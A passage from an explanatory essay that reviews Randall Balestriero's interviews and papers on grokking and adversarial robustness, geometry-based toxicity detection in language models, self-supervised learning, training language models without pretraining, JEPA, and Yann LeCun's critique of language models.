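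However, the attacks made much smaller changes to the input, except on MNIST, where ε was still 0.03. It was 0.01 for the Shakespeare model and 0.0025 for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a twelfth of the smallest setting in the 2024 paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The 2024 networks might also have survived AutoAttack at 0.03, but for colour photographs the better evidence, from AutoAttack, covers only changes far too small to see.

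Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a mechanism based on massive activations, a handful of internal values that grow far larger than the rest in many trained networks. The distance from a neuron's input x to its boundary is |w · x + b| / |w|, where w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. If one coordinate of x becomes huge, this distance usually becomes large for every neuron that gives that coordinate some weight. Small changes to the input then no longer switch those neurons on or off.

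To test this, they set the largest activations to zero. In a small vision transformer, the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged fell from 40% to 22%, and local complexity rose from 48 to 62. Zeroing the same number of random activations barely changed either measure. In the Shakespeare model, the share fell from 59% to 2%, but ordinary accuracy also fell from 63% to 26%, so some of the lost stability may just be general damage to the model. They also don't know why massive activations arise.

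In Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout pretraining, robustness to small changes in the token vectors appeared relatively early, as local complexity fell, without the long wait seen in the smaller experiments. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the huge training set makes robustness appear sooner, which fits the MNIST result with more images. But grokking involves a delay, so this early robustness is weak evidence that language models grok. The robustness was also slight, with only 7% of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions unchanged by the attack.

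### Other explanations of the delay

Much of the research on grokking uses arithmetic and explains the delay through circuits, groups of neurons and connections that carry out a particular computation. Filan (2024) interviewed Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind about one such account, based on circuit efficiency. In this account, the general solution needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay gradually favours it.

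For modular addition, the general solution is partly visible in the weights. A network can store each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two angles wraps round as the sum does after 96. The vectors that represent the numbers then have a few strong frequencies. Manir and Rupa found that five frequencies held about 75% of the energy in two plain networks that had grokked, and 98.5% in a transformer.

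Humayun and colleagues argue that their account fits with this one. The same neurons are on throughout a region, so each region has its own circuit, and fewer regions near the data means fewer circuits. This is a much weaker sense of "circuit", because the angles explain how the network adds, whereas a count of regions doesn't show what it is computing. But the angles don't explain why an image classifier should become robust.

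Prieto and colleagues trace the delay to the optimiser. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant, which changes no predictions. Most of each update goes into this scaling, until rounding errors stop learning. When the researchers removed that component of the updates, the networks generalised without the usual delay. Replacing the softmax with a function that grows more slowly also produced grokking without weight decay. The delay also vanished when they encoded each number as a random string of 14 bits.

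These results also count against the idea that networks grok simply when their weights reach a certain size. Manir and Rupa saw five networks of equal width grok at nearly the same average weight size, about 0.022. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, networks grokked while their weights were growing.

Manir and Rupa trained five four-layer networks for 400,000 steps, and none grokked. This is a weak counterexample to "always", because the networks never fitted their training data and so never reached the stage where a late gain could appear. Manir and Rupa present the failure as an effect of depth, but in their later runs, four-layer networks with twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay grokked five times out of five, which suggests otherwise. Their networks with very weak weight decay are a better counterexample, because they fitted the data and still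 hadn't generalised when training ended. Even these might have grokked later, and nobody tested them on adversarial examples.

Balestriero's later work looks beyond the size of the regions. Four months after the episode, *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, stated that grokking still had no foundational explanation and proposed one based on the slope matrix A. Suppose A has the form cvᵀ and the region has no constant term, so that the network responds only to v · x. A change δ that flips the label without leaving the region must cancel v · x, and the shortest such change has length |v · x| / |v|. This length is greatest when v points in the same direction as x, which makes the templates from the first section scaled copies of the image.

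Penalizing the size of A during training made networks grok much sooner than weight decay did. According to Walker and colleagues, A lines up with the data in this way only if its size stays bounded, and standard training doesn't ensure that. If they are right, networks have to be trained for robustness, which is a much weaker claim than "always".

### Detecting toxic text

The episode's segment on language models includes a chapter on toxicity detection, based on *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* by Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023). They pass a text through an existing model and record seven numbers at each layer. Four are the mean, minimum, maximum and spread, across the text, of the number of neurons that are on for each token. The other three describe how far the tokens lie from the nearest region boundary. Llama2-7B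 has 32 layers, so a text of any length becomes 224 numbers. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples to separate toxic texts from harmless ones, while the language model stays unchanged.

Their main test set, Omni-Toxic, mixes harmless and toxic texts. The harmless texts include 20,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, along with questions from the Dolly data set and clean Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw, a 2017 competition. The toxic half contains Jigsaw's toxic comments and the same 20,000 Pile samples, each with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place.

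They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, as a percentage. Guessing scores 50. The best of six existing classifiers scored 82.08, and a linear classifier on the 224 numbers scored 99.18. A different classifier using only the first three layers scored 94.68 and took about 5 milliseconds per text. Results were similar with Mistral-7B, even though that model had no training on human preferences that might have taught it to recognise toxicity.

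The gap probably overstates the new classifier's advantage. The six rivals were ready-made tools, while the new classifier was trained on the same mixture of texts used in the test. A sentence inserted at random into an unrelated document is also out of place whatever it says, so the classifier may partly be detecting the insertion. A control set with harmless sentences inserted would separate this effect from the detection of harmful content.

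The Jigsaw dataset does not have the problem of inserted sentences. Balestriero and colleagues report a score of 99.88 on its official test set, compared with 98.85 for the competition's best entry. They averaged 86.30 with a simpler classifier, their own test set and only 10% of the training labels. They also found toxic comments that the human raters had marked as clean, which makes a nearly perfect score on the competition's labels surprising.

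It is also unclear how much of the success depends on splines. Llama2 uses smooth activations, so its regions have no sharp edges, but one can still count the neurons that receive a positive input. *Redefining Experts* (2025) found that features combined across a whole layer signal toxicity more reliably than single neurons do, so much of the gain may come from pooling many neurons. The natural comparison is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's internal features without any geometry.

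Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that RLHF, which trains a model on human preference ratings, leaves gaps in its protection against harmful output.

In the episode's description and contents list, safety means toxic text and control over what a model produces. The references include a guide to the EU AI Act, with a note about the Act's restrictions on computing power. No listed chapter or reference concerns catastrophic risk from AI. The episode may still mention it in passing, but a sustained discussion would probably have had its own chapter.

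## The NeurIPS 2022 and April 2025 episodes: self-supervised learning and language models without pretraining

The toxicity detector in the February 2025 episode relies on features that a language model learned in pretraining, its first, general round of training. In his other two interviews, Balestriero discusses how networks learn useful features without labels and whether a language model needs pretraining.

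According to the notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, Balestriero's part of the December 2022 episode was mostly about the "spectral SSL paper" (SSL stands for self-supervised learning). *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) showed that several popular training methods are closely related to much older statistical techniques.

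### Pairs of images

These methods make two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping or flipping it, and train a network to give both copies nearly the same features. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same features, a failure called collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent collapse by pushing the features of unrelated images apart. VICReg, a non-contrastive method, instead requires each feature to vary across images and different features to be uncorrelated.

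Let G be a matrix with G_ij = 1 when images i and j are copies of the same photograph and 0 otherwise, and let z_i be the features of image i. The part of VICReg's loss that pulls copies together is proportional to

Σ G_ij |z_i − z_j|² = 2 Tr(ZᵀLZ), with L = D − G

where the rows of Z are the feature vectors and the diagonal matrix D counts each image's partners. Laplacian eigenmaps, a technique from 2003 for placing linked points close together, minimises the same quantity, Tr(ZᵀLZ), while fixing the scale of Z.

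For two photographs with two copies each and a single feature, the sum is 2(z₁ − z₂)² + 2(z₃ − z₄)². VICReg's variance condition rules out giving all four images the same value, and the values (1, 1, −1, −1) satisfy it with a sum of zero. Laplacian eigenmaps reaches the same answer through the eigenvectors of L, which is why it is called a "spectral" method. Two of the eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), have eigenvalue zero, and the method discards the constant one and keeps the other.

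The equivalence is exact if VICReg's variance and covariance conditions hold strictly and every image has the same number of partners. Ordinary training only penalizes violations of the variance and covariance conditions. Balestriero and LeCun also match Barlow Twins with canonical correlation analysis and SimCLR with ISOMAP, which tries to preserve distances between all pairs of points. Their closed-form solution for SimCLR applies to a variant that uses a squared error instead of the usual loss and a simpler function instead of the softmax.

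SimCLR and Barlow Twins keep only as many independent features as G supports, while VICReg can keep more if the pull between copies is weak. Balestriero and LeCun therefore recommend VICReg with a weak pull when the pairs are a poor guide to the later task.

The theory explains less about why the features are useful. Suppose there are three photographs, two of cats and one of a truck. Any three values with the right variance give a loss of zero, as long as both copies of each photograph share a value. The truck's value could therefore fall between those of the two cats. If a real network gives the cats similar values, the cause must be the network's implicit bias or the choice of alterations, because G doesn't link one cat to the other.

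### Labels are also pairs

In the April 2025 episode, Balestriero went further and argued that supervised and self-supervised learning have the same objective. He was describing *The Birth of Self-Supervised Learning*, another paper with LeCun, but a formula in the 2022 paper already shows the main idea. Let Y be the label matrix, with one row per image and a 1 in the column of its class. The smallest squared error that a linear classifier can reach from features Z is

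½‖Y‖² − ½‖UᵀY‖²

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Z. The last term equals ½Tr(Uᵀ(YYᵀ)U), and the entry of YYᵀ for images i and j is 1 if they share a class and 0 if they don't. The labels therefore affect which features are best only through the list of pairs that belong together. Swapping the names "cat" and "dog" changes nothing.

Balestriero explains in the episode *Prof. Randall Balestriero* that a model can be trained to tell whether two images show the same thing, instead of whether an image shows a car or a dog. Applying this change to least squares gives VICReg or a close variant, and applying it to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gives something more like SimCLR. With the same pairs, both versions learn the same features, up to symmetries that don't matter to a linear probe.

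Balestriero attributes the better generalization of self-supervised learning to its much finer labels. In the limit, every photograph is its own class. A network that only has to separate cars from buses can discard colour and brand, but one that has to tell every photograph apart must keep them. He says this labelling gives the best possible performance on the worst-case later task.

The equivalence is convincing, but the two kinds of learning still differ in how they construct G. Somebody has to pay for labels, whereas consecutive frames of a video provide pairs for free. Balestriero makes much the same point, calling the construction of G the main question and self-supervised learning the more general of the two.

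The equivalence also lets researchers apply methods from supervised learning to self-supervised learning. Current self-supervised losses assume that all concepts are about equally common, which suits ImageNet but not iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which many species are rare. Supervised learning has standard ways to reweight rare classes, and Balestriero said his group was adapting them.

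### Why reconstructing pixels gives poor features

Autoencoders also learn without labels, by reconstructing images. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that this trains a network on the wrong parts of the image. Suppose each image consists of two numbers: the brightness of the background, with a variance of 99, and a small detail that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1. A linear autoencoder that can store only one number per image keeps the brightness, which preserves 99% of the variance but loses the only information that separates cats from dogs.

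To test this on real images, they ranked the directions in pixel space by how much of the variation in the data each one explains. They then removed some directions from all training and test images and trained a ResNet9 classifier on what was left. On TinyImagenet, the directions that explain most, with 90% of the variance in total, gave 45% accuracy. The directions that explain least, with only 20% of the variance, gave 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100.)

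The experiment shows that much of the useful information is in details that barely affect reconstruction error, but "uninformative" is too strong. TinyImagenet has 200 classes, so 45% accuracy is 90 times chance. The second set also contains far more directions, because a few directions explain most of the variation in natural images.

Autoencoders learn the high-variance directions much faster, so they learn the useful details late in training, after the reconstructions already look good. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to the quality of the features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

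The misalignment is small for images without a background and grows with higher resolution and more classes. It also depends on the task. Masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden patches, do much better. According to the paper, masking raises ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%, though the best mask varies between data sets. But Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference in the linear case. Fine-tuning a masked autoencoder raises its accuracy to 84%, so reconstruction can still be a good start for a network that will get more training.

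### Training a language model from scratch

A language model that predicts the next token is also reconstructing its raw input. In the April episode, Balestriero said he wanted to know how much this kind of pretraining teaches a model about language and reasoning. He compared pretrained models with randomly initialised ones on what he calls perception tasks, in which a model classifies an input, for example by judging the sentiment of a text.

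Balestriero expected the randomly initialised models to fail. A model with 7 billion parameters and about 20,000 training texts has 350,000 parameters per example, compared with about 50 for a typical ImageNet network. It could have memorised the texts or learned nothing. But training was stable with ordinary settings, and he said the models overfitted less than a simple network does on MNIST.

In *For Perception Tasks*, Balestriero and Huang (2024) reported that models trained from scratch performed nearly as well as pretrained ones, and sometimes better, even with billions of parameters and only a few thousand labelled texts. The pretrained models had the benefit of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They concluded that the architecture has a much stronger implicit bias than researchers had assumed. In the interview, Balestriero suggested that a huge model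 may end up using a very simple subnetwork, but he had not yet looked inside the models to check.

He also thinks next-token prediction wastes effort on rare tokens that a given task may not need. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) found that stronger weight decay makes models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters much worse at predicting rare tokens. The average loss barely changes, so developers may not notice, even though rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary.

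At the end of the episode, Balestriero discussed a similar problem with averages in climate models. A model can predict temperature or rainfall well on average across the globe but be almost random around islands and coasts, so the global average doesn't help anyone setting policy for an island. He blamed much of this on the choice of architecture and reported that his wavelets reduced some of the bias.

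### A less favourable comparison

*Next Token Perception Score* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Balestriero's own group, is more favourable to pretraining. It compares linear probes on six pretrained models with the same architectures trained from scratch. The models were two versions of Qwen2 and four of OpenELM, with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ten of the paper's twelve data sets, averaged over the six models (five for IMDB).

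| Data set | Task | Probe on pretrained model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment | 94.7 | 84.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 88.0 | 82.7 |
| Climate | Sentiment | 80.0 | 68.8 |
| SMS Spam | Spam | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Intent | User's intention | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Clickbait | Headlines | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 22.4 | 21.6 |
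| Emotion | Emotion in a text | 69.2 | 85.8 |
| Medical | Medical questions | 32.3 | 51.5 |

Cheng and colleagues put the gain from pretraining at roughly 5–10% on sentiment and the difference on spam, intent and clickbait at about 1%. Balestriero's most frequent example in the interview was sentiment, where pretraining clearly helps, even though only a linear classifier is trained on top of the pretrained model and the model without pretraining is trained in full. On IMDB, pretraining reduces the error rate from about 15% to 5%.

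The near-ties are weaker evidence against pretraining than they look. The spam, intent and clickbait tasks are so easy that both methods score about 99%, which leaves almost no room for a difference. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers per question, both methods score barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

Training from scratch scores 17 points higher on emotion. The medical result is doubtful because five of the six models trained from scratch scored exactly 51.5, so they may have given the same answer for nearly every text. The emotion result shows only that the pretrained features don't suit a linear classifier. It doesn't show that training from scratch would beat a fine-tuned model, which was the comparison in the workshop paper.

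To explain the variation, Cheng and colleagues carried the argument about pixels over to text. In a simplified linear model, they worked out which directions in feature space are best for predicting the next token and which are best for the classification task. If the columns of U span the task's directions and P projects onto the next-token directions, the Next Token Perception Score is

‖PU‖² / ‖U‖²

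The score is 1 if next-token prediction keeps everything the task needs and 0 if it keeps none. For a single task direction at 60 degrees to the next-token directions, the score is cos² 60° = 0.25. In one OpenELM model, the task directions separated joyful words from sad ones. The next-token directions mixed joyful and sad words together but separated adjectives from function words such as "the".

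The score correlated strongly with the accuracy of linear probes across the twelve data sets and eight pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also rose after LoRA fine-tuning and predicted how much a model would gain from that fine-tuning. This makes it useful to check before fine-tuning, but computing it requires labelled examples.

### What the comparison leaves out

Classification with labelled data is a small part of what people do with language models. Balestriero said there is "no question" that next-token pretraining is the right approach for generating text. He also expects it to help with reasoning and open-ended questions. A model trained from scratch to identify the job in a description can't determine which of two jobs pays more, because nobody trained it to do so. A pretrained model can often attempt a new task from a written instruction, without labelled examples.

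The workshop paper's full title states that the cost of pretraining outweighs its benefits, but this depends on who pays for the pretraining. Someone who downloads a pretrained model doesn't, and fitting a linear classifier to its features takes much less compute than training billions of weights. The title would be right for a company that pretrained a model only to detect spam, but companies pretrain models for many uses.

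Balestriero also suggested a range of options between the two extremes. Next-token prediction amounts to a huge number of small tasks, each predicting whether a particular token comes next, while sentiment analysis is a single coarse task. A handful of varied tasks might teach a model general features with less compute. He presented this as a research question, and the experiments so far cover only the two extremes.

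### Predicting features instead of raw data

Balestriero objects to tokens because they are too detailed. After the words "I saw this movie for", nobody can know whether the next token will be about minutes or hours, and readers can understand the sentence without knowing. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this problem by predicting the features of missing data instead of the data themselves, so it can ignore unpredictable details.

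Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) applied the idea to language models in *LLM-JEPA*. They train the model to predict the features of one view of some content from another view of it, such as an English description and the matching computer code. The model also keeps learning to predict tokens, because it still has to write the answer. Huang and colleagues report significantly better results than with standard training for models from four families, including Llama3 and Gemma2, on tasks that included writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems.

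*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes the method's main limitation as its need for naturally paired data, since most text on the internet has no second view. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds that closely matched features don't guarantee accurate predictions. It improved on LLM-JEPA by storing earlier training pairs and retrieving relevant ones for extra training. LLM-JEPA is therefore evidence that predicting features can help a language model, but not that it can replace next-token prediction.

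The approach is further along for images, where paired views are easy to make. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents collapse by pushing the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, which looks the same from every direction. This is stricter than VICReg's conditions, which the values (1, 1, −1, −1) satisfied despite looking nothing like a bell curve. Linear probes on ImageNet reached 77.1% with a model of 0.3 billion parameters and 78.5% with one of 0.6 billion. When the features were transferred to other data sets, LeJEPA consistently beat the earlier I-JEPA with a smaller model and less training.

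The Gaussian also makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with hidden variables z, such as the positions of objects, that a network sees only through images. They proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers these variables up to a rotation or reflection. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) restates the setting, in which the variables change from one moment to the next as

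z′ = rz + √(1 − r²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and r, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the world changes. The network learns a feature h(z) with variance 1 and tries to keep it similar at consecutive moments. The average squared change in the feature is 2 − 2c, where c is the correlation between its values at the two moments. A linear feature has c = r, and a purely quadratic one has c = r². With r = 0.9, the linear feature costs 0.2 and the quadratic one 0.38. Higher powers cost even more, so the best feature is linear in the hidden variable.

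Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of worlds they study, only Gaussian hidden variables come with this guarantee. That is a serious restriction, because many important facts about the world, such as whether a door is open or shut, aren't Gaussian. They showed that the guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions fail, and they tested the theory on robot control from pixels. Because of the rotation, each learned feature may also mix several hidden variables, such as an object's height and its distance. *DSReg* (2026) tries to recover the variables one by one.

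### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun draws a much broader conclusion from this line of work. Analytics India Magazine reported that in a talk at NeurIPS 2022 he suggested moving away from generative and probabilistic models. According to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he now thinks language models are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world. He expects the industry to recognise the shift to a new paradigm by early 2027.

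Balestriero's experiments show that next-token prediction can be a poor way to learn features for some classification tasks, but they don't support the broader claim. A method can be wasteful for detecting emotions in text and still produce a model that reasons well, and Balestriero expects pretraining to help with reasoning.

Programmers use language models as coding agents that break a large goal into steps, run the program, check what their changes did, and revise them. This takes planning and some ability to predict what an action will do, at least inside a computer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan.

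Today's systems also learn by reinforcement and use external tools, so LeCun could correctly reply that next-token prediction isn't the only reason they work. But they are still built on pretrained language models, so it is strange to call those models a "dead end."

His point about the physical world is stronger. In mathematics and programming, a model works in text, and a proof checker or test suite can often check its output precisely. A robot in a kitchen doesn't work in text and has no comparable check. Success in those fields is therefore weak evidence that language models can learn to handle objects, which is the problem JEPA is meant to solve.
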